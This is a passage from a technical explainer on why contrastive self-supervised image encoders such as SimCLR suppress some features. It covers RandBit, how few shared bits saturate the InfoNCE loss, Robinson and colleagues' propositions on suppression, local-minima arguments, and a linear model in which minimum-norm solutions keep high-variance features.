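Both digits come from MNIST, so the handwriting of either one identifies an image about equally well. They differ in size, with an 80-pixel digit taking up about half the canvas and a 20-pixel digit about 3%. Random crops probably miss the small digit more often, which makes it less reliable for matching views. But crops miss it just as often when the other digit is also small, and SimCLR then learns it well. The large digit can also overlap the small one, yet the network trained with labels still recognised the small digit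 99% of the time. The main reason SimCLR learns the small digit less well beside a large one must be that a more prominent feature is available for the same task.

The lower temperature delayed the drop but did not prevent it. This is expected, since a low temperature concentrates the gradient on hard negatives, which here are canvases with a similar large digit.

### Random bits shared by both views

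It is hard to say how many bits of information a handwritten digit provides. The third dataset, RandBit, solves this by adding $b$ channels to the red, green and blue channels of each image. Each added channel has the same value, 0 or 1, at every pixel, and a program picks that value at random for each image. Together the channels encode a random number with $2^b$ possible values. (The notation that Chen, Luo and Li use for the number of bits is inconsistent, so $b$ here always means the number of added channels.)

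The augmentations change only the colour channels, so both views of an image have the same bits. The bits are also very easy to learn, since a single convolutional filter can copy a channel that is constant across the image.

Chen, Luo and Li added bits to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and probed the trained encoders for the original classes. Accuracy dropped quickly on all three. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. They tried batch sizes from 128 to 1,024, networks of several sizes, MoCo, and the alternative losses that spread embeddings over other target distributions, but none of these prevented the failure. A lower temperature, or more weight on the spreading term, slightly reduced the decline but also lowered accuracy when there were no added bits. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found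 that wider embeddings reduced suppression on RandBit, though not at 15 bits.

The amount of added information is lower than $b$ for large $b$, because some images draw the same random number. MNIST's 60,000 training images can also have at most 60,000 different codes, so 30 added channels provide just under 16 bits of usable information at most.

In tests on MNIST with otherwise similar settings, Chen, Luo and Li found that the added bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from it. Unlike a contrastive loss, the autoencoder's loss depends on reconstructing the handwritten digit, so it would stay high if the code held only the random bits.

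### How few bits saturate the loss

Chen, Luo and Li suspected that suppression happens because a few shared bits are enough to saturate the loss, but they didn't establish the cause. A short calculation shows how few bits are needed.

Suppose an encoder represents only the $b$ shared bits, so that all images with the same bits get the same embedding. Each anchor has $N$ candidates, one positive and $N-1$ negatives. Each negative has the same bits as the anchor with probability $2^{-b}$, and the $K$ negatives that do are exactly as similar to the anchor as the positive is. At a very low temperature, the other negatives add almost nothing to the sum in InfoNCE. The probability is then split evenly among the positive and the $K$ matching negatives, so $p^+ = 1/(1+K)$ and the loss is $\ln(1+K)$.

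On average, $K$ is $(N-1)/2^b$. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of $\ln(1+K)$ can't exceed the logarithm of the average of $1+K$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+K)\big] \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N-1}{2^b}\right).$$

The table gives this upper limit for 1,024 candidates and for 16,383, the largest number used in the original SimCLR experiments:

| Shared bits $b$ | $N = 1{,}024$ | $N = 16{,}383$ |
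|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 6.93 | 9.70 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 6.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 0.061 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.0155 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.0010 | 0.0155 |

With 1,024 candidates, an encoder can use ten bits to remove at least 90% of the loss that comes from guessing, or 16 bits to remove over 99.7%, without representing anything in the original image. Learning everything about the image would then reduce the loss by at most 0.69 with ten bits, or 0.0155 with 16. The actual averages are about 0.57 and 0.011.

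*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that the mutual information between the two views is at least $\ln N$ minus the InfoNCE loss. An encoder that represents only $b$ bits captures at most $b \ln 2$ nats of mutual information, so its loss can't be lower than $\ln N - b\ln 2$. For five bits and 1,024 candidates, this lower limit is 3.47 and the upper limit is 3.50, so the simple calculation is nearly exact in that range.

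The lower limit on the loss reaches zero at ten shared bits, because ten bits are in principle enough to pick one image out of 1,024. Two crops of a photograph usually share far more information than that. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) makes the same point about natural images and gives it as the reason contrastive methods use large batches or external stores of negatives.

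Chen, Luo and Li also measured saturation directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on images made only of random binary channels, using just the part of the loss that spreads embeddings out. This part levelled off after a few bits, at a point that depended somewhat on temperature and batch size.

In a more recent experiment, the whole loss collapsed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, put a different random patch in the top-left corner of each CIFAR-10 image, and SimCLR's loss quickly fell almost to zero. They then added patches covering a ninth of the image to larger datasets. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 70.23% to 10.00% on STL-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and from 15.28% to 0.10% on ImageNet. Both final figures are exactly what guessing would give. (The encoder had only three convolutional layers, which explains the low starting point on ImageNet.)

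A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, changed in accuracy by less than a point on the same images, but it used a different type of network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the loss. A result from Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. They trained the same small convolutional encoder with their own objective, which requires the embedding of one view to keep all the information that view contains about the other. The encoder reached 52.21% on STL-10 with the patches, slightly more than without them. It avoided this shortcut but learned less from ordinary photographs than it did with SimCLR, which scored much higher on the clean images.

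### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the bits are random and that the encoder reads them without error. RandBit nearly meets both conditions until there are more possible codes than images. The calculation also assumes a very low temperature, and this assumption matters more than the other two.

Suppose the temperature is 0.2 and images with different bits get embeddings at right angles, with similarity 0. Each of these negatives then contributes $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$ times as much to the sum as the positive, and 1,023 of them contribute 6.9 times as much. An encoder that separates every image in this way still has a loss of $\ln 7.9 \approx 2.07$, while one that reads only ten bits has a loss of at most about 2.18. Learning to separate the remaining images would therefore reduce the loss by at most about 0.12. At temperature 0.1, the corresponding limit is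 0.67.

A higher temperature keeps the loss well above zero but leaves less to gain from learning further features. This agrees with the MultiDigits results, where SimCLR lost the small digit sooner at the higher temperature. A high loss therefore doesn't rule out suppression, since much of that loss may be impossible to remove at that temperature.

The calculation also doesn't show what the encoder learns from the remaining gradient. With ten bits and 1,024 candidates, about 63% of anchors still have at least one negative with the same bits. The encoder needs another feature to tell these images apart, but most of these anchors share their bits with only one or two negatives, so a crude feature such as overall brightness may be enough.

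Chen, Luo and Li propose this as a second possible cause of suppression. In their account, a competing feature divides the dataset into groups, and the encoder only has to tell apart the images within each group. The expression inside the logarithm above, $1 + (N-1)/2^b$, can be read as the average number of candidates left in the anchor's group. With ten bits and 1,024 candidates, it is about two. At 16 bits, about 1.5% of anchors have any matching negative, so saturation becomes the simpler explanation.

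### Why larger batches fail as a remedy

A larger batch contains more negatives that share the anchor's bits. But each added bit halves the chance that a negative matches, so the batch has to double with every bit to keep the same number of matches. In the table above, the loss is the same for 20 bits with 16,383 candidates as for 16 bits with 1,024, so a sixteenfold increase in candidates offsets only four bits. Chen, Luo and Li point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

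Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 should offset three bits, but in the researchers' experiments it did little or nothing to protect the representation. MoCo's queue of extra negatives didn't help either. The researchers concluded that reducing saturation alone may not be enough. More negatives with matching bits push the encoder to learn something besides the bits, but they don't ensure that it learns the features that identify a handwritten digit or an object.

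Augmentation was the practical remedy in the experiments on colour. RandBit rules it out by design, because the augmentations never touch the added channels.

### Artificial images and methods without negatives

Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their images are unrealistic. They used artificial features because competing features are very hard to control in a large collection of natural photographs. Few features of a photograph are as easy to read as RandBit's channels, and random crops alter most photographic features at least slightly. RandBit therefore shows that suppression can be complete, but not how severe it usually is. DigitOnImageNet is closer to real cases such as watermarked photographs, and object accuracy fell sharply there too.

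The researchers also concentrated on methods with explicit negatives. They ran only preliminary experiments with BYOL on RandBit and report, without giving figures, that it also suffered from suppression. They expected methods that group images into clusters to suffer from it too, since random bits would define perfect clusters, but left testing this for later work.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, provide figures for BYOL on a different planted feature. Their images each show an MNIST digit on a randomly chosen STL-10 photograph. Linear probes gave these results:

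| Training | Digit | Background object |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Labels for the digit | 96.1% | 11.4% |
| Labels for the background | 12.9% | 56.7% |
| Labels for both | 93.0% | 54.5% |

All three self-supervised encoders did little better on digits than a network trained only to recognise backgrounds. A network trained with both digit and background labels did well on both tasks, so one encoder can represent both features.

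The photograph suppresses the digit here, the reverse of what happens in DigitOnImageNet, so a digit is not always the easier feature. One possible reason is that each DigitOnImageNet image has nine copies of its digit, which makes a crop more likely to include one.

The saturation calculation above depends on negatives, so it cannot explain why BYOL, which has none, lost the digit just as SimCLR did. Removing the negatives was not enough to prevent suppression on these images.

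## Colour, shape and texture: why the loss permits suppression

The saturation argument depends on the number of negatives. With 1,024 candidates, a few shared bits bring the loss close to zero. Robinson and colleagues proved that adding negatives does not always force the encoder to learn the other features. In their model, which has infinitely many negatives, some encoders that ignore a feature completely still reach the lowest possible loss. They conclude that the possibility of suppression is "built into" InfoNCE.

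### Suppressing and distinguishing a feature

In the model, each image has $n$ features, such as colour, shape and texture, written $z = (z^1, \dots, z^n)$. The features are statistically independent. A function $g$ turns them into an image $x = g(z)$, and different feature values always give different images. Both views of an image have the same feature values, and the encoder $f$ maps each view to a unit vector in $d$ dimensions.

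Now fix one feature, for example by looking only at circles, and let the others vary. The embeddings of these images have some distribution over the sphere. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid z^j)$ for this distribution when feature $j$ has the value $z^j$. Robinson and colleagues define two extreme cases:

- The encoder suppresses feature $j$ if $\mu(\cdot \mid z^j)$ is the same for every value of $z^j$.
- The encoder distinguishes feature $j$ if, for any two different values, the two distributions occupy separate regions of the sphere.

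If an encoder suppresses shape, the embeddings of circles and squares have the same distribution on the sphere, so no classifier given only the embedding can do better than guessing the shape. Suppression is a stricter condition than failure under a linear probe. If an encoder distinguishes shape, the embedding determines the shape, though perhaps by a rule too complicated for a linear probe. Many real encoders are between these extremes. The same definitions apply to a set of features $S$, with the joint value $z^S$ in place of $z^j$.

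### Two encoders with the same minimal loss

With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE splits into an alignment term and a uniformity term, as described earlier. For unit vectors, $a^\top b = 1 - \lVert a-b\rVert^2/2$, so up to a constant the limiting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

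Proposition 1 assumes that each feature is a point on a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere, with all points equally likely. It then states that, for any feature, one encoder suppresses it and another distinguishes it, and both reach the minimum of $\mathcal{L}$. The proof constructs the two encoders. With colour and shape as the features, it goes as follows:

1. Different features give different images, and the model assumes that augmentations never turn two different images into the same view. Each view therefore comes from exactly one $z$, and some function can recover the colour from it.
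2. Let $f_{\text{colour}}$ output the colour itself as the embedding. This is possible because colour is a point on the right sphere.
3. Both views of an image have the same colour, so they get the same embedding. The alignment term is zero, its lowest possible value.
4. Colours are spread evenly over the sphere, so the embeddings are too. By Wang and Isola's theorem, an even spread minimises the uniformity term. Since $f_{\text{colour}}$ minimises both terms, it minimises their sum.
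5. An encoder $f_{\text{shape}}$ that outputs the shape reaches the same minimum for the same reasons.
6. The output of $f_{\text{colour}}$ depends only on colour, which is independent of shape, so this encoder suppresses shape. Meanwhile, $f_{\text{shape}}$ gives each shape its own point and so distinguishes shape.

The proof shows that the loss permits suppression, because an encoder that retains no information about shape can be optimal. It does not explain why encoders tend to keep colour and lose shape, since it holds equally well with colour and shape swapped. The optimal encoder that training finds depends on the network and the optimiser, which the next section examines in a linear model.

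### How the tie depends on the assumptions

Both encoders in the proof suppress a feature, since $f_{\text{shape}}$ loses colour. This is partly because the embedding is too small to hold both features. Each feature has as many dimensions as the whole embedding, so no continuous encoder can give every combination of colour and shape its own embedding. A continuous encoder would therefore lose some information under any training objective. With photographs, an embedding may have room for both colour and object class.

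The tie also requires a single feature to vary richly enough to fill the sphere. Suppose instead that colour and shape each take ten equally likely values, and that both views of an image always get the same embedding. An encoder that keeps only colour then uses ten points on the sphere, while one that keeps both features can use 100. If $k$ points are equally far apart, each pair has similarity $-1/(k-1)$, and the uniformity term is

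$$U_k = \ln \frac{e^{1/\tau} + (k-1)\,e^{-1/((k-1)\tau)}}{k}.$$

At temperature 0.5 this is about 0.38 for ten points and 0.04 for 100, and 128 dimensions are enough for either arrangement. The two encoders no longer tie, because the one that keeps both features has the lower loss. With infinitely many negatives, learning a second feature therefore lowers the loss if the first leaves many images indistinguishable.

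Wang and colleagues added random corner patches to CIFAR-10 images. These patches come closer to meeting the proposition's assumption, because a patch varies enough to identify an image by itself. SimCLR's loss fell much more slowly on the same images without patches.

Other models of the data give the opposite result. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) analyses a simple model in which each input has exactly one active feature. In this model, minimising the contrastive loss always recovers all the true features, up to their order. The loss without negatives has infinitely many minima far from the true features, even excluding those where every input gets the same embedding. The contrastive result probably differs from Proposition 1 because no feature in this model can substitute for another. A photograph of a brown dog can be matched by its colour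 or its shape, but an input with one active feature can be matched only by that feature.

The proposition also leaves out much of what augmentations do in practice. Strong colour distortion can make views of a red cup and a blue cup nearly identical, so that $f_{\text{colour}}$ can no longer recover the original colour. The proposition's model excludes this case. The result therefore applies only to features that survive the augmentations, and is not evidence against using a suitable augmentation to remove a known shortcut.

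### Lower loss, worse shape

Robinson and colleagues inferred from Proposition 1 that a lower loss might sometimes go with a worse representation, and tested this on two datasets with known features. Trifeature, by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Each of the 1,000 combinations appears 100 times, so no feature predicts another. Robinson and colleagues made STL-digits by dividing each STL-10 photograph into a three-by-three grid and placing a copy of one MNIST digit in the centre of every cell.

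The researchers used SimCLR to train 33 ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits, varying the temperature or the emphasis on hard negatives. On Trifeature, they left out colour jitter and greyscale conversion to avoid corrupting the colour feature, which also meant that the encoders could still use colour as a shortcut. They then computed every encoder's InfoNCE loss at the same temperature, 0.5, and correlated it with linear-probe error.

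On Trifeature, encoders with a lower loss were better on colour but worse on shape and texture. On STL-digits, they were better on digits but worse on the objects in the photographs. Wang and Isola reported that a lower loss goes with better performance on later tasks. These results show that the relationship can reverse when a task needs a feature other than the one the encoder uses to match views.

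The correlation doesn't show that training longer, or minimising a given loss more thoroughly, damages shape. The encoders had different training settings, and only some had trained on the loss that the researchers later measured. An encoder trained at temperature 0.05 learns to separate close neighbours, which has less effect on the loss when it is computed at 0.5. The encoders might have ranked differently if the loss had been measured at a low temperature. The STL-digits correlation also comes from only seven encoders, with one training run for each setting.

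### What temperature and hard negatives trade away

The same encoders show how two training settings, the temperature and a parameter $\beta$, affect each feature. $\beta$ comes from a sampling method that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, and raising it gives more weight to harder negatives. A low temperature or a high $\beta$ makes instance discrimination harder.

When discrimination was easy, the Trifeature encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Colour is an easy feature because a linear probe can decode it accurately even from a network with random weights. Making discrimination harder improved the representation of shape and texture at the expense of colour. Texture accuracy was higher than shape accuracy at every setting, which is consistent with the texture bias of convolutional networks.

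On STL-digits, harder discrimination likewise improved object accuracy and lowered digit accuracy. At the easiest settings, the trained encoders did worse on objects than an untrained network, so SimCLR training had made object information that was already available harder to extract.

The trade-off probably arises because a low temperature concentrates the gradient on hard negatives. If an encoder relies on colour, its hard negatives are mostly images of similar colour, so it gains little from keeping colour information.

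Proposition 2 covers the extreme case, in which the anchor, its partner and all the negatives have the same value of some set of features $S$. That value may differ from one anchor to the next. The other assumptions are those of Proposition 1, and at least one feature must lie outside $S$. The limiting loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_S(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau} \,\middle|\, z^S_- = z^S\right],$$

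where $z^S_-$ is the negative's value of $S$. The proposition states that every encoder that minimises $\mathcal{L}_S$ suppresses $S$.

To see why, let $S$ be colour, so that red images, for example, have only red negatives. The uniformity term is then an average of separate terms, one for each colour. The encoder $f_{\text{shape}}$ minimises all of these terms at once, because it spreads the images of each colour evenly over the sphere. Any encoder that minimises the average must therefore minimise the term for almost every colour, which requires spreading that colour's images evenly over the whole sphere. The embeddings then have the same distribution whatever the colour, which is the definition of suppressing colour.

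Proposition 2 constrains all optimal encoders, not just some of them as Proposition 1 does. Its condition is also much stronger, because real hard negatives resemble the anchor without matching it exactly. Lowering the temperature or raising $\beta$ only shifts weight towards such negatives. Proposition 2 therefore predicts the direction of the trade-off but not its size. The trade-off led Robinson and colleagues to propose implicit feature modification, a change to the loss that a later section covers.

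The training data determine what negatives have in common, so changing the data should affect suppression even if the loss stays the same. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports such an effect in embeddings trained on audio and text. How the researchers built the training collection determined which attributes the model suppressed. Adding data that explicitly described a suppressed attribute did not fix the suppression, but changing the structure of the collection did.

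### Were local minima to blame?

Before Robinson and colleagues published their result, Li and colleagues had blamed suppression on local minima, solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. They also worked with the limit of many negatives, but on a finite set of embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\mathcal{E}(Z) = -\frac{1}{\tau n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,z_i^\top z_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{z_i^\top z_j/\tau}\Big),$$

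where $\lambda_{ij}$ is 1 for a positive pair and 0 otherwise.

Their argument starts from the best embeddings in a small number of dimensions, which they assume is too small to hold all the information in an image. Appending zeros to each embedding gives vectors in a larger space without changing the dot products, so the loss stays the same. The new gradient is the old one, which was zero, with more zeros appended. Gradient descent that starts exactly at this padded solution would therefore stay there, although the extra dimensions hold no information.

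Li and colleagues add that moving away from the padded solution would lower the loss very little, because the lowest possible loss hardly changes beyond about 200 dimensions. The size of that change depends on the temperature. For embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, the uniformity term is roughly $1/(2d\tau^2)$ when $d$ is large. Going from 100 to 200 dimensions therefore lowers it by about 0.01 at temperature 0.5, but by about 0.25 at temperature 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used in their digit experiments.

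The proof has a larger gap, because it shows only that the padded solution isn't a local maximum. The solution could still be a local minimum or a saddle point, from which some directions lower the loss. The formal statement allows for both, but Li and colleagues describe these points as local minima in much of their discussion. The statement also assumes that every small move in the original space raises the loss to second order. This can't be strictly true in two or more dimensions, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves the loss unchanged.

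A theorem in *Low-rank optimization for semidefinite convex problems* (Journée, Bach and colleagues, 2008) settles which of the two it is. The theorem covers functions that are convex in the matrix of dot products between vectors, with constraints such as unit length. The loss of Li and colleagues is one of these, since its first term is linear in the dot products and its second is a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. Journée and colleagues proved that if the vectors at a local minimum leave a dimension unused, that minimum is also global. A padded solution leaves a dimension unused by construction, so it must be a saddle point unless it is already optimal in the larger space.

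This is because each embedding $z_i$ can move a small distance $v_i$ along the unused dimension, with the rest of the vector shortened slightly to keep its length at one. To leading order, this changes the loss by $v^\top S v$, where $v$ lists the distances and $S$ is a matrix that depends on the current embeddings. If $v^\top S v$ is negative for some $v$, that move lowers the loss. If it is never negative, then by convexity no other arrangement of the embeddings has a lower loss.

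Behnia and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for a contrastive loss that treats all images with the same label as positives. They proved that every local minimum is a global minimum if the embeddings can move freely, there are more dimensions than classes and the temperature isn't too low.

These theorems treat each embedding as a free variable. In a real encoder, all embeddings come from the same weights, so there may be no small change in the weights that moves the embeddings in a way that lowers the loss. Training could then get stuck even though the embeddings are at a saddle point, and saddle points can also slow training. Local minima may therefore cause suppression in some networks, but Li and colleagues' proof does not show that they do.

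Their experiments don't settle the matter either. On the images that combine a digit with a photograph, doubling the embedding from 512 to 1,024 dimensions left SimCLR's digit accuracy at about 16%. Local minima, saturation, or a tie between optimal encoders as in Proposition 1 would each explain this. A better optimiser would be enough if local minima were the only problem, but if an encoder that ignores the digit is already optimal, even perfect optimisation may not recover the digit, and the training task has to change. Li and colleagues changed it by adding a second task, which a later section describes.

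### What the two views must not share

In Robinson and colleagues' model, both views have exactly the same features. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) allowed them to differ. Each input has a hidden description $z$, drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. Its partner has a different description $\tilde z$, whose density given $z$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$. Points closer to $z$ are therefore more likely, and a larger $\kappa$ strengthens this preference.

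Their diversity condition requires that, from almost any anchor, the partner can land in any region of the sphere that has non-zero probability. Under this condition, with infinitely many negatives, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers the hidden description up to a rotation or reflection, so it preserves all distances and loses no information.

The proof treats InfoNCE as a comparison of the true distribution of partners around an anchor with the distribution the embeddings imply. The loss is lowest when the two agree. Taking logarithms of the densities shows that the embeddings must then have the same dot products as the hidden descriptions. An encoder of this kind can make the distributions agree exactly only if the temperature equals $1/\kappa$.

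Ordinary augmentations don't meet the diversity condition. It would require the partner of a dog photograph to show, at least occasionally, any other kind of object. To model this failure, Zaliaduonis and colleagues split the description into a part $u$ that both views share and a part $v$ that varies between them. They then considered an encoder that shrinks the varying part by a factor $\lambda$ and rescales the result to length one. For a positive pair, the similarity is

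$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\, v^\top \tilde v}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\, \lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $\lVert u\rVert^2$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ are both 0.5 and $v^\top\tilde v$ is 0.3. The similarity is 0.80 without shrinking, and shrinking $v$ by a factor of $\lambda = 0.8$ raises it to about 0.84. A slight shrinkage improves alignment in proportion to its size but affects uniformity only at a smaller order, because the embeddings start out evenly spread. The total loss therefore falls below that of any encoder that preserves all distances.

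This result goes further than Proposition 1 because the loss is strictly lower for the distorted representation. However, the distortion only makes the representation less sensitive to what the augmentations vary. It doesn't remove $v$ completely, and it doesn't favour an easy shared feature such as colour over a harder one such as shape.

In experiments on a sphere in three dimensions, the damage was much greater than a slight distortion. Zaliaduonis and colleagues used five functions to turn hidden points into inputs and trained a plain multilayer network on each. They measured how much of the variation in the hidden coordinates a linear function of the embedding could explain, where 1 means perfect recovery. They then repeated the test with the first coordinate held equal within each positive pair:

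| Function producing the inputs | Condition met | One coordinate shared | Shared by negatives too | Shared, encoder built to invert the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Piecewise rotations | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

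Sharing one coordinate was enough to ruin recovery in most cases, even when the inputs were the hidden points themselves. The spiral result varied widely between runs. The network may have kept only the shared coordinate and mapped it to a curve winding around the sphere. This would align every pair and still spread the embeddings out, but a linear function could recover almost nothing from them.

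The "Shared by negatives too" column comes from a modified loss, in which the negatives have the same shared coordinate as the anchor. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that encoders which preserve all distances are among the minima of this loss, though not the only ones. The scores of 0.60 to 0.65 are close to the two thirds an encoder would score if it recovered the two varying coordinates and lost the shared one. That would fit Proposition 2, since the shared coordinate no longer helps to tell the positive from the negatives.

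The last column shows the effect of inductive bias, the restrictions an architecture places on what a network can easily learn. Encoders designed to undo the function that produced the inputs recovered the hidden points almost perfectly in most cases, with the standard loss and the same shared coordinate. Nobody knows the corresponding function for photographs, so a real architecture can provide only part of this help.

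Zaliaduonis and colleagues looked for a similar effect on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR to train three encoders of about 11 million parameters each. A ResNet-18 had the highest linear-probe accuracy, followed by a vision transformer, which builds in fewer assumptions about images, and then a plain multilayer network. All three did best with the full set of augmentations, and removing random cropping widened the gap between the ResNet and the plain network. This agrees with the idea that architecture matters more when augmentations vary less. The evidence is weaker than that from the synthetic experiment, because the true features of the photographs are unknown and convolutional networks usually classify images better than plain ones anyway.

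## A linear model in which training keeps the easy feature

Proposition 1 does not determine which of several equally good encoders training will find. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, by Yihao Xue, Siddharth Joshi and colleagues, studies this question for linear encoders. Many linear encoders reach the lowest possible loss, but only some of them preserve the class of an image. Xue and colleagues prove that, among these lowest-loss encoders, the one with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most across the dataset, even if this means losing the class entirely. They suspect that gradient descent favours such small-weight solutions, which would make the optimiser part of the cause of shortcut learning.

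### Images as sums of features

In the model, an image is a vector of $d$ numbers, made by adding a few features and some noise. Xue and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of dogs and cats. Each feature has its own direction $v_j$, at right angles to all the others, and an image is

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi .$$

The class $y$ is 1 for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, and the subclass $y_{\text{sub}}$ is 1 for a fluffy animal and $-1$ for any other. The third term is the background, which is irrelevant to both. Its index $k$, from $3$ to $K$, and its sign $\rho$ are random, so $k=3$ might mean grass for one sign and forest for the other. Each image has only one of the $K-2$ background features. The constants $\phi_j$ set the strength of each feature, and $\xi$ is noise.

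The class feature is $\phi_1$ or $-\phi_1$ in every image, so its variance is $\phi_1^2$. A given background feature is zero in most images, which reduces its variance to $\phi_k^2/(K-2)$. In this model, one feature is easier than another only in that it has a larger variance and so separates images better. In a photograph, colour is also simpler to compute than shape, but every feature in this model is equally simple for a linear encoder to compute.

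The augmentation keeps all the features and replaces the noise. The encoder is $f(x) = Wx + b$, with $p$ outputs. If $Wv_1 = 0$, turning a dog into a cat doesn't change the embedding, so the encoder has suppressed the class.

Instead of InfoNCE, Xue and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\big)^2\big].$$

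The first term rewards similarity between two views of an image, and the second penalises similarity to other images, whether that similarity is positive or negative. The loss has no temperature and doesn't scale embeddings to length one.

### Why small weights favour large variance

A short calculation without noise, and with unlimited data, shows how the weights decide between features. Treat the bias $b$ as the weights on one more feature, which equals 1 in every image. The mean squares of all the features are then

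$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\quad \dots,\quad \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}.$$

The matrix $A = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^\top]$ contains the average products between outputs. The loss equals $\lVert A - I\rVert^2 - p$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it is lowest when every output has mean square 1 and no two outputs are correlated. If each output is a different feature times a weight, a feature with mean square $m$ needs a weight of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Any choice of $p$ features gives the same minimum loss, $-p$. However, each feature adds $1/m$ to the sum of squared weights, so the sum is smallest for the $p$ features with the largest $m$. Outputs that mix features can't lower it further.

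Theorem 5.1 extends this to noisy images and a finite training set, provided that the number of image dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of training views. Suppose $p \le K$ and $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest values in the list. Then, with high probability, some encoder that minimises the loss represents the class, but the minimum-norm solution has $Wv_1 = 0$.

Take three features and three outputs. The class has strength 0.8 and therefore variance 0.64, and fluffiness has variance 1. The constant feature uses one output and fluffiness another, which leaves a single output for either the class or the background:

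| Variance of the background | Squared weights if the class is kept | Squared weights if the background is kept | Minimum-norm solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 3.56 | 4.78 | Keeps the class |
| 0.64 | 3.56 | 3.56 | Can keep either |
| 0.81 | 3.56 | 3.23 | Loses the class |

Xue and colleagues trained this model by gradient descent on images of 2,000 dimensions. Averaged over ten runs, the weight on the class feature dropped once the variance of the background passed 0.64. At exactly 0.64, the results varied between runs because gradient descent could find either solution.

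The same pattern appeared with 50 features and 50 outputs. Each background feature appears in only one of 48 images, so its strength must exceed about 5.5 to displace a class feature with strength 0.8. A strong but rare background feature can therefore be harder to learn than a weak feature present in every image.

### Does gradient descent find the smallest weights?

Theorem 5.1 describes the minimum-norm solution but doesn't show that training reaches it. For that, Xue and colleagues rely on the fact that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and they only conjecture that this tendency causes the failures they study. Contrastive training of this kind can be rewritten as matrix factorisation, which means approximating a matrix by a product of smaller ones. Researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent on that problem favours small weights, low rank or something else.

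The noise-free calculation gives a separate reason to expect the same outcome. While the weights are small, those on each feature grow exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's variance. In the example where the background has variance 0.81 and the class has variance 0.64, the class weights have grown about 235-fold by the time the background weights have grown a thousandfold. Once the faster features have filled all $p$ outputs, $A$ is close to the identity and the gradient nearly vanishes. This argument depends on small starting weights and works less well when two variances are close, but it doesn't assume that gradient descent minimises the norm in general.

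Xue and colleagues found further evidence in supervised contrastive learning, which treats all images with the same label as positives. Encoders trained with this loss often merge subclasses, such as fluffy dogs and other dogs, a failure called class collapse. Every minimiser of the loss gives all training images of a class the same embedding. Some minimisers still separate the subclasses in new images, because their weights cancel the subclass feature using noise specific to the training images, which new images lack. The minimum-norm minimiser doesn't separate them.

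The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses, using only the superclass labels. Linear-probe accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses kept rising. Accuracy on some classes reached about 80% before falling. A linear simulation also learned the subclass and later unlearned it. It used 5,000 training views in 2,000 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the theorems require.

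These runs show that an encoder can lose a feature it has already learned, as it would if training drifted slowly towards smaller weights. They are weaker evidence about feature suppression without labels, because the supervised loss pulls fluffy dogs and other dogs together, whereas the unsupervised loss treats them as negatives.

### Features that the augmentations disturb

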